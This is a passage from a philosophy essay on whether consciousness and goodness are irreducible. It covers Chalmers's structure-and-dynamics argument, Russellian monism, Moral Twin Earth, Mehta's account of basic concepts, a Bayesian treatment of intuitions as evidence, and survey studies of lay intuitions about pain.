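If he is right, people who hold the ignorance view have to choose among four positions:

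- They can say that consciousness is structural after all, so that once we have explained everything a brain does, there is nothing left to explain. Few physicalists believe this.
- They can say that consciousness is physical although nobody could deduce it from the physical truths, which is identity physicalism.
- They can say that the finished physics will include consciousness as a basic ingredient. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, conscious observation makes wave functions collapse. Consciousness would then be irreducible.
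- They can say that matter has an inner nature, beyond its structure, that accounts for consciousness. This is Russellian monism.

Chalmers concludes that the ignorance view is not a separate position. He thinks McGinn is really a Russellian monist, and Nagel is either that or an identity physicalist.

The last option changes less than the word "collapse" suggests. A Russellian monist can still say that zombies seem conceivable only because we don't know the relevant facts about matter. Chalmers lists Stoljar among those who have proposed versions of Russellian monism. But on this view, the missing facts could not be the kind that physicists and neuroscientists usually discover, because those only add more structure.

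### Today's physics and a finished physics

The claim that all physical truths are structural depends on what "physical" means. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel raised a difficulty about this in 1969, and philosophers now call it Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means whatever today's physicists describe, physicalism is almost certainly false, because their theories are incomplete, since they have no accepted way to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims, and souls would be physical if the finished theory included them.

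Andrew Melnyk responds to the dilemma by accepting that physicalism is about today's physics and may well be false as it stands. He thinks we can still prefer it to its rivals, as scientists prefer theories they expect to revise. Barbara Montero and David Papineau suggest that the important claim is that the basic facts are not mental, whatever else they turn out to be.

The structure-and-dynamics argument faces the same dilemma. If the physical truths are those of today's physics, they are plausibly all structural, but then the argument shows only that nobody could deduce experience from K, the physical truths we know, and the ignorance view allows that. If they are the truths of a finished physics, the claim that they are all structural is a prediction about theories nobody has seen. Stoljar describes a position he calls Nagelian monism, on which the finished theory differs in kind from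 today's and contains the truths that account for experience.

Chalmers replies that he doesn't need the finished theory, only the general claim that physical theories describe structure and change. Relativity and quantum mechanics replaced the old structures with very different ones, but these were still structures. He expects this to continue because physicists introduce new properties to explain observations, and what they observe is itself structure and change. In 1930, for example, Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle now called the neutrino because electrons leaving radioactive atoms carried away less energy than expected, and he gave it the features needed to account for the difference. Physicists would therefore introduce a property only to explain a difference it made to how things move.

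This is a good reason to expect that physicists who keep working as they do now will find only structure. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of every possible physics. Alter and Pereboom ask us to suppose that physicists one day describe the inner natures of things as well. They see nothing in Russellian monism that rules this out, and they hold that the structure-and-dynamics argument does not need the claim that physics is only about structure.

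An anti-physicalist can drop the word "physical" and claim only that experience does not follow from any amount of structure and change. This claim avoids Hempel's dilemma because the definition of structure doesn't mention any physical theory. But it counts against physicalism only if we add the premise that all physical facts are structural. A physicalist can reject that premise and say that the facts we are missing are physical but not structural. Her view would then differ from Russellian monism mainly in what she calls "physical", and Chalmers regards such differences as largely a matter of terminology.

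### Triangles, velvet and cherries

According to Stoljar, the argument fails on every meaning of "structure" that its defenders have offered. On the simplest meaning, a structural truth is a truth about a relation. If three posts stand 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, we can deduce that they form a right-angled triangle. The distances are relations between the posts, but the triangle's shape is not a relation between it and anything else. So truths about relations can entail truths that are not about relations. Some truths about consciousness are also about relations, such as the truth that one pain is worse than another.

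Derk Pereboom proposes a better definition of "structural". The triangle has its shape wholly because of relations among its parts, so he counts shape as structural too. The argument then requires that an experience, such as the feel of velvet, does not consist wholly of relations among parts. Stoljar thinks this is an open question. A woman who strokes velvet and attends to the feeling learns what it is like, but she doesn't learn what, if anything, it consists of. Pereboom answers that for any description in terms of relations, we can conceive of it being true while nobody feels velvet. Stoljar replies that this assumes what Pereboom needs to prove. If the feeling does consist of relations, we cannot really conceive of some such description being true without the feeling, even if we seem to.

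I think Stoljar is right that Pereboom's answer provides no new evidence. It repeats the first premise of the zombie argument, with relations in place of physical facts. Chalmers also appeals to Mary and to zombies when he claims that truths about experience are not structural. So the structure-and-dynamics argument is not a separate reason to trust the intuition of irreducibility. It extends the intuition to undiscovered structures, and anyone who doubts the intuition about known structures will doubt the extension too.

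Mărăşoiu disputes the claim about physical truths with an everyday example. If a bowl of cherries is on the table, that is a truth about physical objects, but he thinks nobody could translate it into the language of particles and fields without leaving something out. If failing to translate a truth showed that it was something extra, we would need a "cherry-bowl dualism" as well as a dualism of mind and body.

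Chalmers can reply that his argument requires only a deduction, and that his ideal reasoner could deduce that there was a bowl of cherries on the table without defining "cherry" in terms of particles. But the reasoner also uses Q, the truths about experience. If she needs Q only to know how cherries look and taste, cherries raise no problem beyond the one about experience. If she needs it even to pick out the bowl among the particles, then a purely structural description leaves out ordinary objects too, and it is less remarkable that it also leaves out pain.

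### Chalmers against Chalmers

The definition of structure includes words for space and time, and in his 2012 book *Constructing the World* Chalmers discussed the idea that spatial words work as many philosophers think colour words do. "Red" picks out whatever property normally causes experiences of red, and "square" would pick out whatever property normally causes experiences of squareness. If a sceptic suggests that the world might contain no space, only something else that gives us spatial experiences, we can then reply that this something else would be space.

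Stoljar (2020), in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argues that this account conflicts with Chalmers's dualism. In a simple form, the conflict is as follows:

1. Something is square.
2. To be square is to have the property that normally causes experiences of squareness.
3. So there are, or have been, experiences of squareness.

Line 1 is a physical truth and line 3 is a truth about consciousness. If line 2 is a priori, then a physical truth a priori entails a truth about consciousness, which Chalmers says never happens. Stoljar thinks the best response is to adopt the ignorance view and reject both dualism and Chalmers's structural account of the physical.

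In an unpublished paper, Melissa Ebbers extends the point to the zombie argument. Chalmers explains words such as "electron" partly by the observations that electrons cause, and observations involve experiences. Ebbers argues that these words would therefore have no meaning in a world without experiences, so such a world could not match ours physically and zombies would be inconceivable.

Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, thinks Chalmers can hold both views with a small change. Suppose a certain mushroom normally causes a peculiar kind of vision. The same mushroom could exist in a world where people never evolved and nobody had visions. Likewise, our experiences may give "square" its meaning, but we can still use the word to describe a world where square things cause no experiences.

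Stoljar had anticipated this, and added a premise that square things in the other world cause there whatever they normally cause here. This premise seems to contain only causal and logical words, but together with the definition of "square" it implies that the other world contains experiences. Roelofs replies with a parallel case. Suppose that a certain shape normally belongs to happy tortoises, and that we name it "the T-shape" for that reason. If we learn that the T-shape belongs, in some other world, to whatever normally has it here, we can deduce that there are happy tortoises there. Nobody would conclude that facts about shape imply facts about happiness, because the deduction depends on comparing the two worlds. So Roelofs restates Chalmers's claim as the claim that, for a single world considered as counterfactual, no truth about experience in that world follows from structural truths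 about that world alone.

This removes the contradiction but may not give Chalmers all he needs. His argument that zombies are possible relies on what is true of worlds considered as actual, whereas Roelofs's claim is only about worlds considered as counterfactual. Chalmers prefers to keep the simpler formulation and answer Stoljar differently.

Chalmers first argues in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies* that dualism needs only one truth about experience that the physical truths do not entail. The experiences of a particular dog play no part in giving "square" its meaning, so the physical truths could still hold if the dog were a zombie. He also says he never accepted the simple account of spatial words. Space plays other roles, for example in how things move and interact, and he thinks that whatever played those roles in a zombie world would deserve the name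 "space".

Chalmers's main reply distinguishes two kinds of concept. Everyday concepts of distance and weight are older than physics and may involve how things look and feel. Physicists use different concepts. We can define mass*, for example, as the property that plays the role of mass in the laws of physics, such as resisting acceleration, without mentioning experience. If we do the same for every physical term, P becomes P*, a description in purely structural terms. Chalmers finds it extremely plausible that P* without Q is conceivable. Mass and mass* are the same property under two concepts, so a world that makes P* true also makes P true. He can then run the zombie argument with P* and keep the everyday concepts for his reply to the sceptic.

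I think this clears Chalmers of inconsistency, but it also brings back an older problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Russell in 1928. If all you know about three things is that some relation links the first to the second and the second to the third, you know hardly anything, because any list of pairs counts as a relation, so one is bound to fit. A purely logical description tells you little more than how many things there are.

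Chalmers's description also includes laws and causes, which rules out arbitrary lists, but Stoljar thinks it still contains too little. If you knew every structural truth about the time before life began, you would know that certain objects had certain properties connected by laws, but he thinks you would not know that a volcano had erupted. Chalmers replies that many philosophers of physics accept that physical descriptions are purely structural, and that Stoljar gives them no reason to change their minds apart from Newman's objection.

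Chalmers faces a trade-off in describing structure. The less his description includes, the clearer it is that pain does not follow from it, but the more likely it is that volcanoes don't follow either. If a description leaves out too much for volcanoes to follow from it, the fact that pain doesn't follow is no evidence that pain is something extra. If he adds enough for volcanoes to follow, such as our ordinary grasp of space, we have to ask again whether the description is purely structural.

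### What has the charge?

The rewritten law about protons states that some property plays a certain role, but not which property it is. The rules of chess likewise specify how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. Russell argued in 1927 that all of physics is like this. He later wrote that physicists' equations describe how events change, but that "physics is silent" about what changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, a Russellian monist holds that some properties underlie the structure that physicists describe, as a ball's roundness underlies its tendency to roll, and that these same properties account for consciousness.

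Russellian monists disagree about what these properties are. Some think they are very simple experiences, so that there is something it is like to be an electron. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. Others think they are not experiences themselves but amount to experience when matter is organised in the right way, as in a brain. The astronomer Arthur Eddington leaned towards something like the first view in 1928. He observed that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings. Our own brains are the one case where we also know something of what lies behind the readings, and there we find consciousness.

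The view is attractive because it identifies what has the structure that physics describes. It lets pain help move the hand without adding a force to physics, because the properties that make up the pain also underlie mass and charge. It also explains why zombies seem conceivable. We imagine a being with the same structure as ours and forget that its matter might have a different inner nature, or none.

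But nobody knows how the inner natures of billions of particles could add up to one person's pain. Chalmers, who finds Russellian monism in some ways the most appealing view, considers this easily its most serious problem. William James raised a version of it in 1890. It seems that any group of conscious subjects could exist without forming a further subject. Some Russellian monists answer that we may not be able to detect the parts of our experiences by attending to them. The taste of a soup can seem simple although it combines salt, sweet and sour. This might explain why we don't notice the parts, but it doesn't explain how they combine.

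Another objection to the structure-and-dynamics argument is that, if the underlying properties are not experiences, it seems Mary could learn all about them in her black-and-white room and still not know what it is like to see red. Alter replies that nobody could fully express truths about these properties in the colourless language of her textbooks. We know too little about the properties to tell whether he is right. But if people would find it as easy to conceive of them without pain as to conceive of structure without pain, the intuition that pain is irreducible has little to do with structure and applies to every fact that isn't already about experience.

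A physicalist can also reject Russellian monism by denying its premise that something underlies structure. If so, nothing beyond structure has the charge, and only structure could account for pain. Russellian monists reply that this leaves a world without any substance or qualities, which they find hard to believe.

### Is this Broad's mistake again?

Broad and Descartes judged what lower-level facts could explain by the laws and mechanisms they knew, whereas Chalmers's structure-and-dynamics argument makes a claim about every law of structure and change. Quantum mechanics undermined Broad's suggestion that chemical bonds might be emergent, but it would not have undermined a claim like Chalmers's, because it is a theory of structure and change. Chalmers's argument is much closer to Broad's claim about the smell of ammonia, which Broad expected to hold however well chemists understood the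 molecule. To that extent, it avoids Broad's mistake about chemistry.

Awret (2019), in *Neo-Naturalism, Conciliatory Explanations, and Spatiotemporal Surprises*, distrusts attempts to set limits on science by reasoning alone, and mentions one that failed. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician George Boole worked out what he called "conditions of possible experience", inequalities that the frequencies of any observed events would have to satisfy. Itamar Pitowsky later pointed out that quantum mechanics violates them.

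Physicists can prepare pairs of photons, or particles of light, so that if both photons meet polarising filters set at the same angle, either both get through or neither does. Suppose that whether each pair would get through is fixed in advance for filters at 0°, 30° and 60°. Any pair with different results at 0° and 60° must also have different results either at 0° and 30° or at 30° and 60°. So the share of pairs that differ between 0° and 60° cannot be greater than the other two shares added together. Quantum mechanics predicts that the two photons behave differently in 25% of pairs when the filters are 30° apart and in 75% when they are 60° apart. Since 75 is more than 25 plus 25, the prediction exceeds this limit, and experiments of this kind have agreed with quantum mechanics.

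The arithmetic is correct, but the reasoning assumes that each photon has a definite result for all three angles, including those at which nobody tests it, and that this result doesn't depend on how the other filter is set. Before quantum mechanics, hardly anyone would have thought of these as assumptions. Boole's case shows that a claim can be wrong even when it seems to cover every possible theory, but it doesn't show that Chalmers has made a similar mistake.

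If Chalmers's argument has a hidden assumption, it probably concerns experience. Lindemann's result about the circle shows what it takes to rule out methods that nobody has tried. With a ruler and compass we can construct only those lengths that we can reach from a given length by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots, and his work implies that no such steps lead to π. Mathematicians could prove this because they had exact descriptions of both the tools and π. Chalmers has a fairly exact description of structure, but for pain he has only what we know from feeling it. That may be enough, since someone in pain seems to know very well what pain is. But people who have felt pain still disagree about whether structure could amount to it, and neither side has a proof.

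## Why do moral properties also seem irreducible?

Some philosophers judge goodness irreducible just as firmly as others judge pain irreducible. Suppose a woman lies to spare her dying father some bad news. Two friends who know all the facts may still disagree about whether she did the right thing, and neither expects a discovery in physics to settle it. So ignorance of physics probably doesn't explain the intuition about goodness. If the intuition about pain has the same source, ignorance of physics probably doesn't explain that one either.

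The friends already know how everyone felt, so more facts about experience wouldn't settle their disagreement. Even Chalmers and Jackson left open whether their ideal reasoner could deduce moral truths.

### Moore's open question

Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, argued that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. He compared it to yellow: physicists can say which light waves make us see yellow, but those waves are not what we mean by the word, and nobody would have looked for them without first noticing the colour. Similarly, all good things may share some other property, such as being pleasant, but a philosopher who finds that property has not defined goodness. Moore called the mistake of thinking otherwise the naturalistic fallacy.

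Moore tested definitions of "good" by asking whether the things that fit them are good. He found it plausible at first sight that being good means being what we desire to desire. A junior banker may wish that he enjoyed crushing his rivals as much as his boss does, so he desires to desire crushing them. We can still ask whether crushing them is good, and that is a different question from whether he desires to desire it. By contrast, someone who asks whether a certain bachelor is unmarried has not understood the word "bachelor". Moore thought that for any natural property, roughly one that scientists could investigate, we can sensibly ask whether something that has it is good. He concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

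The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) collects several replies to Moore. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question, because someone who sincerely thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will not find it an open question whether pleasant things are good. A correct definition might also be hard to recognise. Moore tried only a handful of definitions, and Stephen Finlay points out that if "good" has one correct definition, it has infinitely many incorrect ones, so we should expect a long run of failures.

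Naturalists think that moral properties are natural ones, but most of them don't need to define moral words in natural terms. Around 1820 it was an open question whether water is H2O. Chemists understood both terms, and some thought water was HO, but it was H2O all along. An open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and expressions with different meanings can name one thing. Moore's argument therefore counts against naturalists who claim that moral words *mean* the same as scientific ones, but not against those who claim to have discovered that moral and natural properties are identical.

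### Could goodness be like water?

Chemists could discover what water is because they had samples of it to examine. In the 1980s Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink argued that we can investigate goodness in much the same way, by its causes and effects. Sturgeon argued, for example, that Hitler's evil character explains both what he did and why we judge him evil. Boyd suggested that goodness might be a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. On his theory, people's word "good" refers to whichever property regulates their use of it, so that over time the things they call good tend to have that property.

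Sturgeon thinks goodness is a natural property, but he doesn't think we need to be able to name it in non-moral words. If someone asks which natural property it is, he can answer "goodness". He rejects the label "reductionist" if it implies offering definitions, but he holds that moral facts are nothing but natural facts, which makes goodness reducible in the sense that matters here.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this proposal with a variation on Hilary Putnam's story about a planet whose rivers contain XYZ. Our word "water" refers to H2O, and the same word refers to XYZ when people there use it. If a visitor from Earth looks at one of their rivers and says "that isn't water", and a local says "yes, it is", both are right and they don't disagree.

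On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "good" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. But suppose our use is regulated by whether an act produces the most happiness overall, and theirs by whether they could will everyone to act in the same way. A visitor from Earth says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a local says that it would not. If "good" works like "water", each is right about a different property, so they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly do disagree, and conclude that "good" doesn't get its reference the way "water" does. According to Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the case threatens any naturalist theory on which moral words refer to sufficiently definite properties.

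Moore had similarly argued that if one philosopher defines "good" as pleasure and another as the object of desire, neither can prove the other wrong, because they are talking about different things.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen defends Boyd by asking what would happen if both communities kept reasoning carefully and without bias. On Boyd's theory, a community refers to moral goodness only if its members can find out about it. If the two communities' opinions would converge, they were probably talking about the same property, and Boyd can agree that they disagree about it. If their opinions would never converge, at least one community cannot find out about moral goodness even by reasoning carefully, and Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer clear that they share a subject.

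His answer is less convincing where opinions never converge. The visitor and the local may still have to decide together whether to kill the innocent person, and they would disagree about what to do even if neither could ever persuade the other. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) suggests how a naturalist could accept this. The two people's moral judgements might describe different natural properties, while the conflict is between their final judgements about what they ought to do, which express attitudes and describe nothing. This keeps moral properties natural, but only by separating them from the judgement that settles what to do, which seemed hardest to reduce.

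### Are moral facts just too different?

David Enoch argues that facts about what people ought to do are "just too different" from natural facts to be natural facts themselves. He means facts that have real authority over how we should act, unlike the rules of etiquette, and he thinks no natural fact has this authority by itself. Derek Parfit similarly thought that a fact about what we ought to do could no more be a natural fact than a river could be a sonnet.

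Parfit goes further than Moore, who pointed out that our concepts don't tell us that goodness is pleasure. Parfit thinks our concepts rule out identifying any moral property with a natural one, just as the concept of a number rules out 379 having parents. Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, doubts this. Justice can't be the number 4 because the two belong to different categories, but he sees nothing in our concepts that stops justice from being a natural property that all and only just things have.

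Bedke thinks Parfit needs to add that having a moral concept means grasping the nature of the property it refers to. Some philosophers believe this about pain, because feeling pain seems to be enough to know what it is. Bedke finds it harder to believe about wrongness, which is a property of actions, not a state of the person thinking about them. Philosophers who have examined their own moral thinking have also failed to find any such insight. Elizabeth Anscombe thought the special force of the moral "ought" was left over from a way of thinking that people had abandoned. But Bedke grants that naturalists have trouble explaining why moral thoughts seem to carry authority, and that those who say we project our feelings onto the world are offering only a metaphor.

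Mark Schroeder tries to explain the intuition in a way that naturalists can accept. He thinks that we can define every moral concept in terms of having a reason to do something, and that a person has a reason to do something, roughly, when doing it would help to satisfy one of her desires. He regards this second claim as a discovery, like the composition of water, that nobody could make by analysing the concept of a reason. On his view, moral concepts therefore have many connections with one another and none with concepts such as desire, and this makes moral facts seem unlike natural ones. Enoch thinks a real difference between moral and natural facts better explains the missing connections.

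Francén and Moberger (2023), in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*, reply that Enoch's intuition counts equally against his own view, on which moral facts are non-natural. No experiment could show that 7 is a prime number, so this is presumably a non-natural fact, but it doesn't tell anyone how to act. If natural facts are too different from moral facts because they lack authority, then so are the known non-natural facts. Moral facts would then be neither natural nor non-natural, so there would be none. Francén and Moberger imagine someone who hears of an animal that breathes fire and concludes it can't be a mammal because no known mammal does this. No other known animal breathes fire either, so the fire is no evidence about whether it is a mammal.

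They allow that the intuition may still show that moral facts are in a class of their own, whether or not science can investigate them. This concedes much about reduction, because a property with its own nature could have effects that scientists detect and still be over and above the lower-level facts, as emergentists thought some properties of living things might be.

### Jackson's argument from supervenience

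Jackson argues that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we could in principle specify them without using any moral words. He starts from a principle that most philosophers accept whether or not they are naturalists, that two possible worlds can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If two thefts are exactly alike in what the thief does, intends and causes, and in everything around them, one can't be wrong and the other permissible. The argument then runs:

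1. Take any wrong act, and let N₁ be everything true of it that we can state without moral words. Any possible act with N₁ is wrong.
2. Do the same for every other possible wrong act, to get N₂, N₃ and so on.
3. Let N be the property of having N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on. Necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has N.
4. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are the same property.
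5. So wrongness is N, which is a descriptive property.

Critics usually object to line 4. No figure made of straight lines could have three angles without having three sides, or the reverse, but many philosophers think these are different properties. Others doubt that an endless list joined by "or" describes a genuine property. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen reject the starting principle. They think moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity, so a world could match ours in every natural respect and have a different morality.

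Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't explain wrongness. Someone who knew all of N would know that certain cases of cruelty and fraud were on the list, but not what shared feature put them there. With temperature, by contrast, physicists can explain why a gas and an empty oven will both warm a cold spoon, even though different lower-level facts underlie the temperature of each.

According to *A Critical Assessment of Shafer-Landau's Ethical Non-Naturalism*, Jackson discussed consciousness and moral properties together as cases of alleged emergence. But his starting principle reveals a difference between them. Many people can conceive of zombies, whereas few would say they can conceive of a world exactly like ours, including everyone's feelings, in which it is fine to torture children for fun. Goodness seems irreducible even to people who are sure that other facts guarantee it.

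*Troubles on moral twin earth* (Horgan and Timmons, 1992) revives J.L. Mackie's complaint that if there were objective moral facts, their dependence on other facts would be very strange. Horgan and Timmons hold that we should be able to explain any dependence of this kind, and that we can explain how the mental depends on the physical. Naturalists can easily explain the moral dependence, since if moral facts are natural facts, they can't vary while the natural facts stay the same. Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau appeal to moral laws instead, much as emergentists appealed to laws connecting parts with wholes.

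### One explanation for both gaps?

Despite this difference, Mehta argues in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps* that experience and value resist reduction for the same reason. He assumes that Chalmers and Jackson are right that ordinary reductions begin with an a priori truth about what would count as the thing being reduced. We know a priori what would count as water, and we can then infer from a full description of the world that H2O is water.

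Mehta thinks that no suitable a priori truth exists for experience. We may know a priori that experiencing orange is a certain combination of experiencing red and experiencing yellow, but to apply this we must already have concepts of experience. Similarly, what is good for someone may be what she has a certain kind of reason to desire, but "reason" is itself a normative concept. However many facts we collect in other terms, we have no way to tell which of them would amount to an experience or a reason.

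Some moral and non-moral concepts do seem to be linked a priori. For example, we may know a priori that killing a person purely for sport is wrong. Mehta replies that we can learn from such truths when an act is wrong, but not what wrongness is. This fits Jackson's argument well, since we can be certain that other facts guarantee the wrongness of a murder and still be puzzled about what wrongness is.

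Some reductions fail without leaving a gap of this kind. Quarks may have no parts, in which case nobody will ever reduce them to anything else. But physicists would have learned this from experiments, and nothing in the concept of a quark rules out parts.

Someone who thinks that experience and value are irreducible has a simple explanation of Mehta's comparison. On this view, the proposed reductions of experience and value are probably false because they don't come with an a priori truth of the right kind, as all the ordinary reductions do.

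Mehta thinks moral properties seem irreducible because of how our concepts work. The concept of a bachelor refers to bachelors by way of other concepts, such as "man" and "unmarried". A person has only finitely many concepts, and they can't all depend on one another in a circle, so some must refer to things without help from any others. Mehta calls these basic. If a concept is basic, we can't know a priori, in other terms, what it is to be the thing it refers to, even if that thing is an arrangement of particles. Identity physicalists explain the gap about pain by the special way in which we think about our own pains, and some philosophers of ethics explain the gap about goodness by the connection between moral concepts and plans. Mehta's explanation covers both cases, while each of these covers only one.

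He imagines a creature with built-in detectors for hydrogen, oxygen and chemical bonds, which applies its concept of water whenever they respond. This concept doesn't depend on any others, but it refers to H2O, so a basic concept needn't refer to a basic ingredient of the world. Chalmers could object, as he did to Balog's yogis, that once the creature knew what set off its detectors, it would have no questions left about water. So the example shows that basic concepts can refer to things that aren't basic, but not that having such a concept would leave the creature as puzzled about water as we are about pain.

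The concept "this" is more helpful to Mehta. When I point at a table and think of it as *this*, there is no a priori account in other terms of what it is to be *this*, yet nobody infers that the table is irreducible. Mehta's opponents usually agree but treat such concepts as a special case. They have some grounds for this, because a person who learns where she is and what she is pointing at has no further question about the table.

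Mehta also has to explain why our concepts of experience and value are basic. He suggests that evolution gave us specialised systems for perceiving things and for steering our preferences, and that we formed basic concepts to pass information between these systems and the rest of our thinking. His opponents can reply that the concepts are basic because experience and value are. Mehta admits that their explanation is more elegant, but his requires no new basic properties. He suspects that there are similar gaps about belief, the self, space, time and causation, so anyone who infers a basic ingredient from every gap may end up with many of them. Needing fewer basic ingredients favours Mehta's explanation, but it doesn't show that pain or goodness is reducible, since a basic concept can also refer to something basic.

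Neither explanation gives much support to the ignorance view. If the gap exists because experience is irreducible, no undiscovered physical fact will account for pain. If it exists because our concepts are basic, it would remain even after physicists had discovered everything, so we don't need ignorance to explain it. Mehta points out that supposing experience or goodness to consist of some unknown basic "goo" doesn't help explain either one unless we already think of the goo as conscious or good.

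Stoljar's best reply is to deny that the cases of pain and goodness are alike. He wants to explain why zombies seem conceivable, and goodness raises no such puzzle, because we don't seem able to conceive of the other facts without it. He could then say that ignorance of physical facts produces the intuition that pain is irreducible, and that something else produces the intuition about goodness. This is consistent, but he would need separate evidence that the two intuitions have different sources, since Mehta's explanation would cover both without appealing to unknown facts.

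## How much is an intuition of irreducibility worth as evidence?

Mehta and his opponents agree that pain and goodness seem irreducible, but disagree about why. If pain seems irreducible because it is, the intuition is good evidence about what pain is. But if it seems irreducible because of how human concepts work, it would seem so even if it were reducible.

An intuition of irreducibility is evidence if irreducible properties produce it more often than reducible ones do. Similarly, a smell of gas in a kitchen is a reason to suspect a leak because people smell gas more often when there is a leak than when there isn't. Pigliucci (2011) denies that intuitions can be evidence and regards them as hypotheses that scientists or philosophers have yet to examine, but the fact that someone has a hunch can still bear on whether the hunch is true.

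### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how often people have the intuition about irreducible properties or about reducible ones, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unexplained properties are irreducible. Someone who knows nothing else about one of the 1,000 should think there is a 10% chance that it is irreducible. If people have the intuition about 90 of the 100 irreducible properties, the hit rate is 90%. They will also have it about some of the 900 reducible ones, and that fraction of the 900 is the false-alarm rate.

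If the false-alarm rate is also 90%, people have the intuition about 810 reducible properties. Then 900 properties seem irreducible and 90 of them are, so the chance that any given one is irreducible is still 10%, and the intuition is no evidence. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, the 90 correct intuitions come with 450 mistaken ones, and the chance rises to 90 in 540, or 17%. If it is 5%, there are 45 mistaken ones, and the chance is 90 in 135, or 67%.

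The result also depends on the starting probability. The table gives results for starting probabilities of 10% and 50%.

| False-alarm rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 5% | 67% | 95% |

By Bayes's theorem, we should multiply the starting odds that a property is irreducible by the intuition's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Only this ratio matters, so an intuition that few people have can still be strong evidence if it is ten times as common for irreducible properties as for reducible ones.

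These percentages measure how confident a person should be. They don't imply that the nature of pain is a matter of chance. If pain is a brain state, it could not have been anything else. Similarly, a mathematician could reasonably have been 80% confident of Euler's conjecture, although it was false all along.

Dualists and physicalists mostly disagree about the false-alarm rate, which is how often a reducible property would seem irreducible. Balog and Mehta in effect argue that it is close to 100% for pain, because our concept of pain would make it seem irreducible even if it were a brain state. Stoljar thinks the rate is high because people who lack the relevant physical facts will fail to see a connection that exists. Cutter and Chalmers think careful reflection on experience would rarely mislead us so badly.

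### Which past cases count?

One way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to look at history. Broad was wrong about temperature, Driesch about embryos and Descartes about conversation. Funkhouser (2012), in *A Call for Modesty*, argues that the physical sciences' success with other mysterious phenomena gives us some reason to think that the physical facts guarantee experience too. In an online discussion of the paper, the philosopher Mark Sprevak replied that this reasoning works only if experience is relevantly like the earlier cases. People inclined to dualism will point to differences, such as that we know our experiences by introspection, so the record may persuade only those who already accept the conclusion.

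A list of famous mistakes cannot give us the false-alarm rate, which is the share of reducible things that seem irreducible. We also have to count the reducible things that did not seem irreducible, just as a doctor measuring how often a test gives false alarms has to count the healthy patients who tested negative as well as those who tested positive. Rust and the tides puzzled people for centuries, but few judged that no facts about smaller things could ever account for them. If we count all such cases, the false-alarm rate may well be below 5%, and the intuition about pain would be strong evidence.

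A physicalist can fairly object that rust is a poor comparison for pain, because we don't know rust by having it. The best comparison would be with other properties that we know by having them and that scientists have since reduced. But there are no agreed cases of this kind, so we can only compare pain with the many cases that differ from it in this respect.

The hit rate is uncertain too. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and other physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism as mechanical effects in a hidden medium, the ether. Physicists eventually gave up, and they now treat electric charge as a basic property. Charge was irreducible to mechanics, but it didn't seem so to Kelvin, who expected a mechanical explanation. This is only one case, but it suggests that 90% may be too high.

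Since history doesn't settle either rate, some philosophers and psychologists have studied living people instead. If they can find out what produces the intuition, they may be able to tell whether it would arise even if pain were a brain process.

### What do people think science can explain?

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked 317 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love and having headaches. Participants also rated each phenomenon on one of six features, such as how complex it was or whether only humans had it.

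People most doubted that science could explain phenomena involving a feeling that only the person having it can know. Across the 46 phenomena, this feature had a correlation of −0.67 with belief in a scientific explanation, compared with −0.06 for complexity. A second group of 218 people rated separate parts of the feature. The most important part was the idea that an outside observer can guess at an experience but can't truly know about it. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether there is something it feels like to have the experience added little.

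So the mind's complexity alone doesn't explain why people doubt that science can explain some parts of it. This fits the view that experience seems special because of the way we know it. But participants also doubted that science could explain abilities they thought made humans exceptional, and wanting to be exceptional is a poor guide to what physics can explain.

Few people were sceptical about simple sensations. Fischer and Sytsma report that only 7% of participants in one of these studies denied that science could one day fully explain having headaches. Among 299 Berkeley students, the number of psychology courses taken was almost unrelated to their answers.

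But "explain" is a loose word, and a dualist can accept that scientists will one day explain when headaches occur and what causes them. Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, therefore asked about reduction more directly. He told 58 people that every pain comes with activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. He also told them about water and H2O. 81% agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain *is* just that activity. On average, their agreement was about as strong for pain as for water.

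Díaz got similar figures from 64 other people, although he gave some of them less information or none. He then tried to bring out the intuition by telling 60 people that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that it is controversial whether they are the same thing. Agreement fell to 47% for the claim about explanation and 57% for the claim about identity. Some people who rejected the identity wrote that pain is more than brain activity, and others that brain science is still at an early stage. Only about a quarter of all the participants gave the first kind of reason, and the people who sorted the answers often disagreed about how to classify them.

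In a final study of 119 people, those who thought the science was good and complete were less likely to see pain as something more than brain activity. People who reflected more carefully or paid more attention to their feelings were no more likely to see pain that way. Díaz concludes that the intuition comes from doubts about the science and that consciousness probably poses no hard problem.

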